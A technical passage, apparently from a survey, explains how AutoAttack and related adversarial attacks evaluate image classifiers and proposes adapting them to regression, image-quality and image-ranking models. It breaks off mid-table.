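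FAB has no step size to choose, because the formula gives the distance. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the result, since multiplying them by ten turns 3/60 into 30/600, which is the same distance. But the direction of each step still comes from gradients, so FAB can fail on a model whose output changes in jumps.

The original version needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which requires too much computation when there are hundreds of classes. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class at a time, again for nine classes.

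### Square Attack and random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. It can be run under an l∞ budget.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour channel to either ε above or ε below the original, again at random.
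3. Run the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model picks a wrong class or the queries run out.

Pixel values stay at the limits of the budget because successful l∞ changes usually have that form. Squares suit convolutional networks, which process images in small patches of neighbouring pixels. The l2 version cannot change each pixel independently, so it moves part of the budget from one window of the image to another.

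In AutoAttack, the first square covers about 80% of the image. That share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so on a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image the side shrinks from 29 pixels to 4. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote this schedule for 10,000 queries. AutoAttack keeps it but stops at 5,000, so two later halvings never happen.

Misleading gradients don't affect a random search such as Square Attack, but the search can stop too soon. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts against the model by Xiao and colleagues. Robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 20.44% on the full test set at the standard setting. The whole suite's figure of 18.50% was also well above what the longer random search reached.

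### The fixed settings and their purpose

*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the documentation for the code, lists the standard version's settings. The last column below shows roughly how many passes an image that withstands every attack requires, counting each forward or backward run of the network as one pass.

| Attack | Setting | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 iterations, no restarts | 200 |
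| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries, one run | 5,000 |

AutoAttack's attacks are diverse because they combine two APGD objectives with a minimum-distance search and a gradient-free search. They need no tuning because APGD sets its step size automatically, the DLR loss is scale-free, and FAB uses a distance formula. The attacks still contain constants, such as the 75% rule and the size of the first square, but Croce and Hein kept them the same across all datasets, models and budgets.

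The remaining choices limit computation. The targeted attacks use nine target classes however many classes the model has, the white-box attacks run for 100 iterations, and there are no random restarts. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. AutoAttack+, a version that takes more compute, adds untargeted DLR and FAB runs and uses five restarts for the untargeted attacks.

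*Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against one adversarially trained model, APGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of images in 74 seconds. Adding targeted DLR raised the success rate to 32.2% and the total time to 556 seconds. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the time to 2,449 seconds but didn't fool the model on any more images. The results were similar for two other robust models.

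The results were different for a fourth model, which is known to mask its gradients. The two APGD attacks together succeeded on 75.6% of images, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are not worth running on models that do not mask gradients. That advice helps only testers who already know that the gradients are sound, but a fixed suite is meant for testers who don't know this. The case for dropping FAB is stronger, although the order of the attacks puts it at a disadvantage here because it gets credit only for images that both APGD attacks missed. In the 2020 study, FAB was the strongest single attack on several models.

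### What the 2020 study found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for l∞ budgets and 6 for l2. The models classified MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The largest drop was for an MNIST model, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

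For the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the developers had reported 52.81%. They had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The comparison is not exact for every model, because some developers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models. Neither difference is likely to explain gaps of 30 points.

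The individual attacks varied greatly in reliability. For each attack, Croce and Hein measured the most that its robust accuracy on any model exceeded that of the best single attack on the same model.

| Attack | Models with a lower figure than reported (of 49) | Largest shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 |
| Targeted FAB | 39 | 59 |
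| Square Attack | 17 | 70 |

The figure for Square Attack covers only the paper's main results. An additional model in the appendix kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but 0.01% under targeted DLR, a gap of more than 88 points. Square Attack was still the best single attack on most MNIST models, and on all nine it produced lower accuracy than the models' developers had reported. Targeted DLR had the best record overall, but used alone it would have overstated robustness by nearly 12 points in its worst case.

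### Models that behave randomly

Croce and Hein changed the suite for models that use fresh randomness on every run. APGD uses the untargeted losses and averages 20 gradients computed at the same image before each step, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Square Attack keeps a new square only if the average loss over 20 runs improves, and it stops after 1,000 iterations because each one takes more computation. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary, where a slight variation in the model can undo the attack.

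They then classified the altered images five times and averaged the results. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine evaluations of randomised defences, and by more than 10 points in seven. Cross-entropy, the least reliable objective on deterministic models, worked best on these defences. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, so the altered image is still misclassified when the randomness changes.

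The randomised version in the published code runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks, each with 20 gradient samples, so it contains no gradient-free attack. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness, which is that the code judges whether an image fools the model from a single run. An altered image that fools the model one time in five can pass that check by luck, and the model will usually classify it correctly on later runs. Their modified code changes how AutoAttack selects altered images.

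A recent result shows why testers need other attacks besides the randomised version. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the suite's white-box attacks for a network with randomly initialised internal states. Accuracy was higher under Square Attack, at 81.81%, which they rightly say is expected when gradients are informative. But adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred to theirs lowered accuracy to 70.59%. An attack without access to the model therefore lowered accuracy six points further than the white-box attacks did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. They acknowledge that stronger attacks designed for their model might lower accuracy further.

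### A minimal test that is still in use

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence because it performed well on every model they tried, with moderate computation and no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted it as its standard evaluation in October 2020. According to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard generally accepts only deterministic models with usable gradients and no optimisation loop.

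AutoAttack remains the usual test six years after its release. Habibi and colleagues describe the standard version as the common choice for deterministic CIFAR classifiers. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) used its four standard attacks on face-recognition models with and without defences against reconstructing training photographs. Every model scored zero at the customary budget of about 8/255, so the results did not distinguish them. They then repeated the test with much smaller budgets. At 0.0005, an undefended model kept 89.9% accuracy, while one of the defended models still scored zero. AutoAttack's attacks are fixed, but the tester chooses the budget, and a poor choice can make even a sound suite uninformative.

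### What the attacks need from a model's output

AutoAttack's code requires a model to return one logit per class, but a quality model returns a single rating. Some parts of the suite would still work with that rating, while others need several classes. Croce and Hein wrote AutoAttack only for classifiers, so the last column below is derived from the definitions above and is not a published result.

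| Component | What it needs from the output | With a single number |
|---|---|---|
| APGD's search | One quantity to increase, and its gradient | Works, with the rating or its error as the objective |
| Cross-entropy loss | Probabilities for at least two classes | **Fails**: the only "class" always has probability 1, so the loss and its gradient are zero |
| DLR loss | At least three logits, or four in the targeted form | **Fails**: there are no other logits to subtract |
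| Nine target classes | A ranked list of wrong classes | **Fails**: there are no classes to aim at |
| FAB | The logits of two classes and their gradients | **Fails** unless the tester defines a boundary, such as a rating that counts as an error |
| Square Attack's search | A quantity to compare before and after each change | Works, with the rating or its error as the quantity |
| Square Attack's loss | The correct class's score and its strongest rival's | **Fails**: there is no rival |
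| Test of success | A predicted class | **Fails** unless the tester sets a tolerance |

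## Building a suite for regression models

Because a quality model has no classes, the tester must decide how wrong a rating can be before it counts as a failure. That decision also determines what the attacks should increase.

### Three definitions of failure

Suppose the model rates a photograph at 0.52 when its true quality is 0.50, and changes within the perturbation budget can raise the rating to 0.55 or lower it to 0.10.

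The tester can record the largest absolute error, here 0.40, the distance between the lowest rating and the true value. The tester can instead record a one-sided shift, which is either the largest rise (0.03) or the largest fall (0.42) from the rating of the unaltered photograph. The tester can also set a tolerance τ and count the photograph as a failure if any attack pushes the error beyond it. With a tolerance of 0.10, this photograph fails. The share of photographs that pass is a robust accuracy, as for a classifier.

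Two searches, one upwards and one downwards, supply all three figures. Write D↑ for the largest rise, D↓ for the largest fall and e for the error on the unaltered photograph, f(x) − y. It follows from these definitions that

$$
\max_{x'\in S}|f(x')-y| \;=\; \max\big(D_\uparrow+e,\;\; D_\downarrow-e\big).
$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 and 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40.

The tolerance can decide which of two models looks better. If one model's worst error is 0.09 on every photograph, its robust accuracy is 100% at a tolerance of 0.10 and zero at 0.05. A model whose worst error is 0.02 on half the photographs and 0.30 on the rest scores 50% at both. Testers should therefore fix τ before running any attacks, based on how much error is acceptable in the intended use.

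A one-sided shift makes sense when attackers gain from moving the score in only one direction. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud et al., 2023) tests only attacks that raise quality scores, because such manipulation already happens. Some video encoders, for example, have an option that tunes the video for a higher score from VMAF, a learned quality model, and this can make the picture look worse to viewers.

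### The true value or the clean prediction

Nguyen and Raff use the true value as the reference point for measuring error, whereas Antsiferova and colleagues use the clean prediction, the model's output for the unaltered input.

Measuring the shift from the clean prediction needs no labels, so a tester can use any collection of photographs. But a useless model that rates every photograph 0.5 gets a perfect score, because its predictions never shift.

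Measuring from the true value avoids that problem but mixes ordinary inaccuracy with vulnerability. One of Nguyen and Raff's datasets asks a network to predict the number of murders in a community. Their defence reduced the mean squared error under PGD sevenfold, from 2,010 to 287, but the defended network's error was already 7.3 times lower without any attack, at 252 compared with 1,840. The attack added about 14% to the defended network's error and 9% to the undefended one's. On their Boston house-price data, the defence did reduce vulnerability. The two networks had almost equal errors without an attack, but PGD raised the defended network's error from 14.8 to 25.0 and the undefended one's from 14.7 to 48.9. Reporting clean errors next to attacked ones lets readers tell these cases apart.

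Comparing shifts across models also requires a common scale, since a rise of 5 is small on a 100-point scale but large on a 10-point one. Antsiferova and colleagues rescaled every model's ratings so that those from before the attack ran from 0 to 1, then adjusted for differences in how the ratings were distributed.

### Changes that leave the true value alone

Both reference points assume that the correct answer stays fixed during an attack, which is nearly true for small changes to photographs but can be badly wrong for tables of data. Nguyen and Raff let the attacker alter any feature by up to 0.1 in normalised units. The murder data include income per head and the police budget, and a community with a different income may really have a different number of murders. Another of their datasets describes what computer programs do when they run, and arbitrarily altered values may not match any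 program that someone could write. The tester should limit the attack to features that a real attacker could change without changing the answer.

Where some change in the true value is unavoidable, the tester can allow for it. If the true value can change by at most s within the budget, a prediction more than τ + s from the original true value is wrong by more than τ, whatever the new true value is. With a tolerance of 0.10 and an allowance of 0.02, only predictions more than 0.12 from the original true value would count as errors. This rule can be derived from the definitions of τ and s, but s is difficult to find.

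Nguyen and Raff faced the same difficulty in designing their defence. They wanted to penalise a network only when its output varied more than the true value did, but they did not know how the true value varied. They estimated it from the difference between each training example's label and that of its nearest neighbour. A tester could use that estimate for s, but it would often be too large, because the nearest neighbour may lie well outside the perturbation budget.

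If an attack's noise never improves the photograph, a one-sided test that looks for rises in a quality model's rating needs no allowance for changes in true quality. The correct change in the rating is then zero or negative, so any rise differs from it by at least the size of the rise.

### One output leaves two directions

AutoAttack gets some of its diversity from running APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR. These losses combine the gradients of several logits in different proportions, so they push an image in different directions. Neither loss works for a model with one output.

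No other choice of loss can restore that diversity. For any differentiable objective g of the prediction, the chain rule gives

$$
\nabla_x\, g\big(f(x)\big)=g'\big(f(x)\big)\,\nabla_x f(x).
$$

The factor g′ is a single number that can be positive, negative or zero, so the objective can push the prediction up, push it down or have no effect. The table applies this derivation to the obvious candidates.

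| Objective | Its gradient at x′ | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation from the clean prediction, (f(x′) − f(x))² | 2(f(x′) − f(x))∇f(x′) | Zero at the clean input, so the attack cannot start there |
| Squared error, (f(x′) − y)² | 2(f(x′) − y)∇f(x′) | Pushes in the direction of the existing error |
| Absolute error, \|f(x′) − y\| | ±∇f(x′), with the sign of the error | Follows the same path as squared error |
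| The prediction, f(x′) | ∇f(x′) | Pushes up |
| Minus the prediction, −f(x′) | −∇f(x′) | Pushes down |

The first objective, which seems natural for a tester without labels, fails on every differentiable model when the attack starts at the clean input, because the deviation and its gradient are both zero there. APGD would spend all its iterations at that point and report no shift. Starting from a slightly altered photograph solves this, but the direction of the attack then depends on chance. If the first alteration happens to lower the rating, APGD will search for changes that lower it further.

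Squared error against the true value has a less obvious weakness, although it is the right choice for attacking a linear regression model. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) shows that the strongest l∞ attack on such a model moves every input value by the full budget, with signs taken from the gradient of the squared error. An attacker can raise or lower a linear model's prediction by equal amounts, so it is best to enlarge the existing error.

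A network's prediction may fall much further than it can rise. In the example with a true quality of 0.50 and a clean rating of 0.52, an attack that maximises squared error pushes the rating up to 0.55, for an error of 0.05. Lowering the rating could produce an error of 0.40, but the attack would first have to pass through 0.50, where the error is zero. Haldar and Song also analyse an idealised attack that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The objective never decreases along its path, so this attack can never cross the point of zero error. Real attacks take finite steps and might jump over that point, but only by luck.

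Adding absolute error to squared error would make the suite larger without making it stronger. The two gradients have the same direction, and APGD uses only the sign of the gradient under an l∞ budget and its direction under an l2 budget. Both runs also halve the step size at the same iterations, because Croce and Hein's rules depend on whether the objective has increased, and squared error increases exactly when absolute error does. Apart from numerical rounding, the two runs therefore produce the same images. The same holds for any other loss that always increases with the absolute error.

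The tester can fix this by running APGD once on the prediction and once on its negative. As long as the error keeps its sign, one of these runs follows the same path as the squared-error attack, so the tester can leave that attack out.

### Members that add diversity

Since the loss cannot supply the variety, it has to come from the starting point, the place in the model where the attack takes its gradient, and the search method. The suite below is derived from AutoAttack's components, but it has not been published, and nobody appears to have validated it.

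Random starts let a gradient-based attack reach different peaks. Haldar and Song show that a smooth objective divides the input space into regions, and that following the gradient from anywhere in a region leads to the same stationary point. An attack that always starts at the original photograph stays in that photograph's region unless a large step carries it out. AutoAttack uses no restarts, but it makes nine targeted runs with different objectives. A regression suite can only push the prediction up or down, so restarts matter more.

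Many scoring models finish with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes an unlimited number h into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of the rating is then

$$
\nabla f=f\,(1-f)\,\nabla h.
$$

If h is 20, the rating is about 0.999999998, which a 32-bit number rounds to 1. The factor 1 − f in the gradient becomes zero and the attack stalls, as it does on an overconfident classifier. Attacking h directly avoids this. The sigmoid is increasing, so whatever lowers h also lowers the rating. Away from the extremes, the gradients of h and f point the same way, so the attack is no weaker for targeting h.

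One of Nguyen and Raff's results may show this effect. They use a sigmoid output only for their dataset of computer programs, where the network predicts a malware risk score. For networks trained with a penalty on the gradient, the mean squared error was 0.169 under FGSM and 0.157 under ten-step PGD. The weaker attack therefore did more damage, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Nguyen and Raff do not interpret the difference as masking, and it could easily be chance, since the results varied by about 0.04 between retrained networks.

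FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class, needs a boundary to cross. A regression tester can supply one by choosing an output level τ′. Nguyen and Raff describe earlier defences that rest on a simple estimate: a budget of ε changes the output by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. (The dual norm is the sum of the absolute values for an l∞ budget and the ordinary length for an l2 budget.) Setting that change equal to the distance from the current output to τ′ gives the regression version of FAB's formula:

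$$
d=\frac{|f(x)-\tau'|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_q}.
$$

Suppose the blurred photograph has a rating of 0.30, the level is 0.40 and the absolute values of the gradient add up to 5. The estimated distance is 0.10/5 = 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The attack moves there, measures again and continues as FAB does, with the same pull back towards the original. A tolerance of τ around the true value y gives two levels, y + τ and y − τ, so the attack runs twice.

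As with FAB, one pair of runs covers every budget, but the attack stops soon after crossing the level, so it is poor at finding the largest error. It also uses the same gradient as APGD, so it fails when that gradient is zero.

Square Attack, the random search, can run twice, keeping each new square that raises the rating in the first run and each one that lowers it in the second. A version that measures the largest error should use all its queries instead of stopping at the first failure, because a rating that has moved by 0.10 may still move by 0.30. A table of house prices has no neighbouring pixels to form squares, so there the search could change a random group of features and shrink the group on the same schedule.

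The table below shows a first draft of the suite for a single-output image model. The last column gives the number of passes, counted in the same way as for AutoAttack.

| Member | What it attacks | Runs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD from the original image | Value before the sigmoid | Up and down, 100 iterations each | 400 |
| APGD from a random start | Value before the sigmoid | Up and down, 100 iterations each | 400 |
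| FAB's analogue | The levels y + τ and y − τ | Two, 100 iterations each | 600 |
| Square Attack | The final rating | Up and down, 5,000 queries each | 10,000 |

The total is about 11,400 passes, most of them from Square Attack. AutoAttack uses 9,700 on an image that withstands every attack. A tester who cares about only one direction can halve the total. The iteration counts and step rules come from experiments on classifiers, and only a large comparison could show whether they suit regression models.

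### A model small enough to check by hand

A linear model with three inputs shows what each member contributes. Let

$$
f(x)=w\cdot x,\qquad w=(0.5,\,-0.3,\,0.2),
$$

with an l∞ budget of 0.1. The prediction rises most when the first and third inputs go up by 0.1 and the second goes down by 0.1. The rise is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1, and the largest fall is the same. With an l2 budget of 0.1, the largest shift would be 0.1 times the length of w, or about 0.062.

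At x = (1, 0.2, 1.5), the model predicts f(x) = 0.74. A single gradient step raises the prediction to 0.84, the exact maximum. FAB's analogue is also exact, because its linear approximation is the model itself. It estimates that reaching 0.79 takes a change of size 0.05/1 = 0.05, which is correct. As a loss, the squared deviation from the clean prediction fails even on this model, because its gradient at x is zero.

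If we round the output to one decimal place, the model returns 0.7 for x. The output is constant near x, so the gradient is zero and APGD finds no shift in either direction. FAB's analogue would have to divide by zero.

Random search can still find the true worst shift in the output, which is 0.1 in both directions. If it moves each input up or down by the full 0.1, there are eight possible changes, and they shift the unrounded value by 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.10. Any rise of at least 0.01 takes the value to 0.75 or more, which rounds to 0.8, and three of the eight changes do this. Only one change lowers the output, by taking the unrounded value to 0.64, which rounds to 0.6. Ten random trials would miss the rise less than 1% of the time and the fall about 26% of the time.

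The fall matters more than the rise if the true value is 0.74. The clean output of 0.7 is then off by 0.04, an output of 0.8 by 0.06 and an output of 0.6 by 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.10, a tester who searched only for increases would pass the model, even though its error at 0.6 exceeds the tolerance.

Trying random changes separately would not work on a photograph with hundreds of thousands of values, so Square Attack builds on each success. Rounding the model's output also hinders this strategy, because Square Attack undoes any square that leaves the output unchanged, even if it raised the value before rounding. Keeping such squares would let the search drift across regions where the rounded output is constant. Attacking the unrounded value is better still, if the tester has access to it.

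### Published tests on tables and small images

Nguyen and Raff tested networks with a single hidden layer and retrained each one six times. On undefended networks, the mean squared errors under FGSM and ten-step PGD differed by less than 2% on five of the six prediction tasks. They were 48.3 and 48.9 for house prices, for example, and 516 and 522 for locating a slice of a CT scan within the body. The exception was again the malware data, with errors of 0.278 and 0.322. Networks this small may be almost linear within the budget, and Haldar and Song show that one step is optimal against a linear model. In that case, a second gradient-based attack would add little information.

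Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, also used only FGSM and PGD when comparing a new training method with five others on six datasets. They define a stable model as one whose prediction under attack stays close to its prediction on the clean input, but their attacks increase the loss against the true value. The attacks also had different budgets. FGSM used 0.1 on four tabular datasets and 1/255 on two image datasets, while PGD took five steps of 0.1 within a budget of 0.3. A larger error under PGD could therefore come from its better search or its larger budget.

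The difference is greatest on the images. In one collection, the model estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. For the new method, the root-mean-square error was about 8.7 years on clean photographs, 10.8 under FGSM and 12.1 under PGD. The paper gives a single PGD budget, 0.3. If that budget applies to the photographs, it was 76 times larger than the FGSM budget but added only about 1.2 years to the error. Such a small increase would be a reason to check that the attack works before concluding that the model is robust. The networks also add random noise to an internal layer, so if the noise stays on during testing, the attack should average gradients over several runs.

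In one case, California house prices, the choice of attack changed the order of the methods. The new method had the lowest error under FGSM, 0.635 compared with 0.641 for the runner-up, but under PGD the runner-up had the lower error, 0.732 compared with 0.755. The paper's summary, that the new method outperforms the others under both attacks, omits this exception.

### Models that output a number for every pixel

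Some regression models return a map of numbers. An optical flow model, for example, estimates how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two video frames. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) point out in *CosPGD* that PGD adds up the errors of all pixels and may keep enlarging errors that are already large while other predictions stay correct. Their attack spreads the errors more evenly across pixels.

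1. Convert the prediction and the true value at each pixel into sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, in the way that a classifier turns logits into probabilities.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is higher when the prediction is closer to the truth.
3. Multiply each pixel's loss by that similarity, add up the results and take an ordinary PGD step.

CosPGD starts from random noise and uses a budget of about 8/255 with steps of 0.01. A targeted version tries to make RAFT, an optical flow model, predict no motion anywhere, and it gives more weight to pixels that are still far from that target. On two video datasets, CosPGD brought RAFT's output closer to the target than PGD did and left fewer areas where the original motion remained visible. It also did more damage than PGD to a model that sharpens blurred photographs.

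Agnihotri and colleagues observe that regression has no absolute measure of correctness for a pixel, so SegPGD, an earlier attack that sorts pixels into right and wrong, cannot be used. For optical flow, they plot how many pixels have predictions within each distance of the attacker's target. This is also a failure criterion, suited to attacks that aim for a particular output.

When a model outputs a map of numbers, the gradient of the total loss is a weighted sum of the gradients for all pixels. Losses that weight the pixels differently give different attack directions, so a suite could run both PGD and CosPGD. A model that outputs a single rating does not have this advantage. Step 1 would turn any one number into 1, so the similarity would always be 1 and CosPGD would be the same as PGD. In the targeted version, the weight is 1 minus the similarity, so it would be zero and the attack would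 not move. By the published formula, the same would happen to a depth model with one number per pixel, unless the tester normalised across pixels instead. These consequences are derived here and are not results from the paper.

### Benchmarks of image-quality models

The benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues is the study closest to a suite. They ran nine attacks on 15 no-reference quality models, using about 2,000 hours of GPU time, and published the code. Every attack increases the rating itself, divided by the model's range, so the benchmark corresponds to the upward run in the draft suite.

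Four of the attacks belong to the FGSM family. One takes a single step, one takes many, and two add momentum to the iterative version. Three others each prepare one noise pattern for a given model and add it to every image. The last two limit how visible the noise is, one by keeping the mean squared change fixed and the other by hiding the noise in textured areas.

The results for the HYPER-IQA model show how misleading the one-step attack can be. The benchmark measures how far an attack shifts the whole distribution of ratings, with positive values for a rise and negative values for a fall. The last two columns below give results for the fixed-pattern attack whose noise was trained directly and for the attack that keeps the mean squared change fixed.

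| Quality model | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Iterative with momentum | Fixed pattern | Fixed squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPER-IQA | −0.406 | 1.366 | 1.387 | 0.072 | 0.848 |
| LINEARITY | −0.220 | 1.284 | 1.218 | 1.022 | 0.816 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.823 |
| MANIQA | 0.499 | 1.403 | 1.225 | −0.390 | 0.698 |

FGSM was meant to raise HYPER-IQA's ratings but lowered them, probably because its single step overshot. HYPER-IQA would rank as the most robust of the 15 models under FGSM alone, but eleventh under the iterative attack.

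The nine attacks have much in common. The three iterative members of the FGSM family produced similar scores on HYPER-IQA (1.366, 1.387 and 1.396). All nine rely on the model's gradients, either during the attack or while preparing the noise pattern, so a model that masked its gradients could defeat them all. Adding a transfer attack, such as the one *SEGA* (2025) presents for no-reference quality models, would be one way to address this weakness.

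The attacks also have different budgets. One sets the pixel limit for each image based on another quality model's rating of it. The fixed patterns come in three strengths, and the benchmark averages over them. Taking the worst result for each image would therefore mostly favor the attack with the largest budget.

The benchmark's overall results average or pool all the attacks. MANIQA ranks first with the smallest average rise in ratings, 0.104 on a scale where ratings before the attack run from 0 to 1. The ratings of the least robust model, FPR, rose by an average of 2.591, more than twice the full range of that scale. Part of MANIQA's lead comes from the fixed patterns, which lowered its ratings. If each model were scored on the attack that damaged it most, CLIP-IQA would be first and MANIQA twelfth. Antsiferova and colleagues note that CLIP-IQA withstands the FGSM family better.

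Gushchin and colleagues use a common budget and a more varied set of attacks: FGSM, C&W, AutoAttack and FACPA, which uses a trained network to generate the noise. They tested four versions of each of three models that compare a picture with its original. AutoAttack produced the lowest rank correlation with human ratings for eight of the twelve versions, and C&W for the other four. The strongest attack sometimes differed between versions of the same model. On the undefended version of TOPIQ, AutoAttack gave a lower correlation than C&W (0.269 against 0.284), but on a version with an earlier form of adversarial training, C&W gave a lower correlation than AutoAttack (0.513 against 0.552). The main text does not explain how AutoAttack's classification losses apply to a single score, so those figures are hard to compare with results from a regression suite built from known parts.

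None of these studies reports a suite that is fixed, diverse and scored by the worst result for each input.

| Study | Attacks | Same budget for all | Gradient-free member | Use of several results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Raff | FGSM, ten-step PGD | Yes | No | Separate averages |
| Yu and colleagues | FGSM, five-step PGD | No | No | Separate averages |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Mainly PGD and CosPGD | Yes | No | Separate comparisons |
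| Antsiferova and colleagues | Nine | No | No | Averaged or pooled |
| Gushchin and colleagues | FGSM, C&W, AutoAttack, FACPA | Yes | Square Attack, in standard AutoAttack | Separate correlations |

A suite that meets all three conditions may exist in a related field such as depth estimation or forecasting. A suite for image quality still needs a common budget, a gradient-free search with a stated objective, and a record of the worst rating for each photograph.

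## Building a suite for image ranking and similarity models

The quality model in the image library rates each photograph on its own. Other search systems compare photographs with a query image, such as a shopper's picture of a lamp. A network turns every image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that describes its content. Similar images should have nearby embeddings, so the system ranks candidate images by the distance between their embeddings and the query's. Embeddings commonly have length 1, in which case the distance between any two is at most 2.

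### Three ways for a ranking to fail

A tester can count a flipped pair as a failure, such as when an attack moves product B ahead of product A. Another criterion is a lost top result. *Deep Image Retrieval is not Robust to Label Noise* (2022) calls a search successful if the nearest candidate has the same label as the query, and defines Recall@1 as the share of successful searches. A tester can also record the shift in an item's rank percentile, which is its position as a percentage of the list's length, with 0 at the top and 100 at the bottom.

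These criteria can rate the same attack differently. In a list of 1,000 products, an attack that swaps the first two flips one pair and may make the top result wrong, but it moves each product by only 0.1 percentile points. An attack that lifts a product from 900th to 100th place moves it by 80 points but doesn't change the top result. Recall@1 is the right criterion for a filter that judges an image by its nearest neighbour, and the percentile is right for a shop worried about dishonest sellers.

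The tester must also decide which image the attacker alters. Altering a candidate changes only that item's distance from the query. Altering the query changes every distance, which can disrupt the rest of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues note that a search with a perturbed picture of a lamp may return shelves and toasters. They therefore add a penalty that grows when the items most relevant to the original query fall in the ranking.

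The penalty can make the attack weaker. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, a later paper from the same group, reports results for an attack on an undefended model that ranks photographs of cars. With a budget of 2/255, the attack pushed a top-ranked car down to an average percentile of 10.0, but with 8/255 it reached only 3.8. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so the true worst case cannot be milder. The paper attributes the weaker result to the penalty, which comes to dominate the objective, so the search stops lowering the target while it repairs the rest of the list. Without the penalty, the attack reached 99.6 at 8/255.

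### From ranks to inequalities

A rank is a whole number that changes only when one item's distance passes another's. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has nothing to follow. Zhou and colleagues replace the rank with a set of inequalities. Candidate c ranks ahead of candidate x for query q if d(q, c) < d(q, x), where d is the distance between embeddings. To raise c, their candidate attack minimises the total amount by which these inequalities fail:

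$$
L_{\mathrm{CA+}}(\tilde c,Q;X)=\sum_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{x\in X}\big[\,d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x)\,\big]_+
$$

Here c̃ is the altered candidate, Q is the set of queries for which the attacker wants it to rank highly, and X is the set of all candidates. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. Reversing the signs inside the brackets gives an attack that moves the candidate down the ranking.

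Suppose a query has three candidates, A at a distance of 0.40, B at 0.60 and C at 0.90, and the attacker controls C. The table shows C as the attack brings it closer to the query.

| Distance of C | Gap to A | Gap to B | Loss | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the first two rows the loss halves although the rank stays the same, so the attack can tell that it is making progress.

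With a single query, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of C's own distance multiplied by the number of candidates still ahead. PGD under an l∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same steps as an attack that reduces the distance directly. A candidate attack on one query is therefore limited in the same way as an attack on a regression model with one output. It can only push the distance down or up, whatever loss it uses. This follows from the formula and is not a result from the paper. Using several queries does add directions, because each query contributes its own gradient, with a weight that depends on how many items are still ahead. A query attack has even more freedom because it changes all the distances.

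In the 2020 experiments on handwritten digits from MNIST, a randomly chosen candidate started near the 50th percentile, where lower percentiles are closer to the top of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues raised it to 44.6 with a budget of 0.01, to 12.7 with 0.1 and to 2.1 with 0.3. When they tried to raise it for ten queries at once, the largest budget brought it only to 17.9. The later paper suggests this is because a candidate cannot be close to two queries that are far from each other. Lowering a candidate was nearly as easy for ten queries as for one (92.9 against 93.9), because the ten queries in that attack resembled one another.

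### The Empirical Robustness Score

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* combines nine white-box attacks in an Empirical Robustness Score, the nearest thing to a fixed suite for ranking models. All nine use 32 iterations of PGD. The perturbation budget is 77/255 with a step size of 3/255 for two datasets of small greyscale images, and 8/255 with a step size of 1/255 for three datasets of colour photographs. The paper converts each raw result to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more robust.

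| Attack | What it tries to do | Raw result z | Converted result |
|---|---|---|---|
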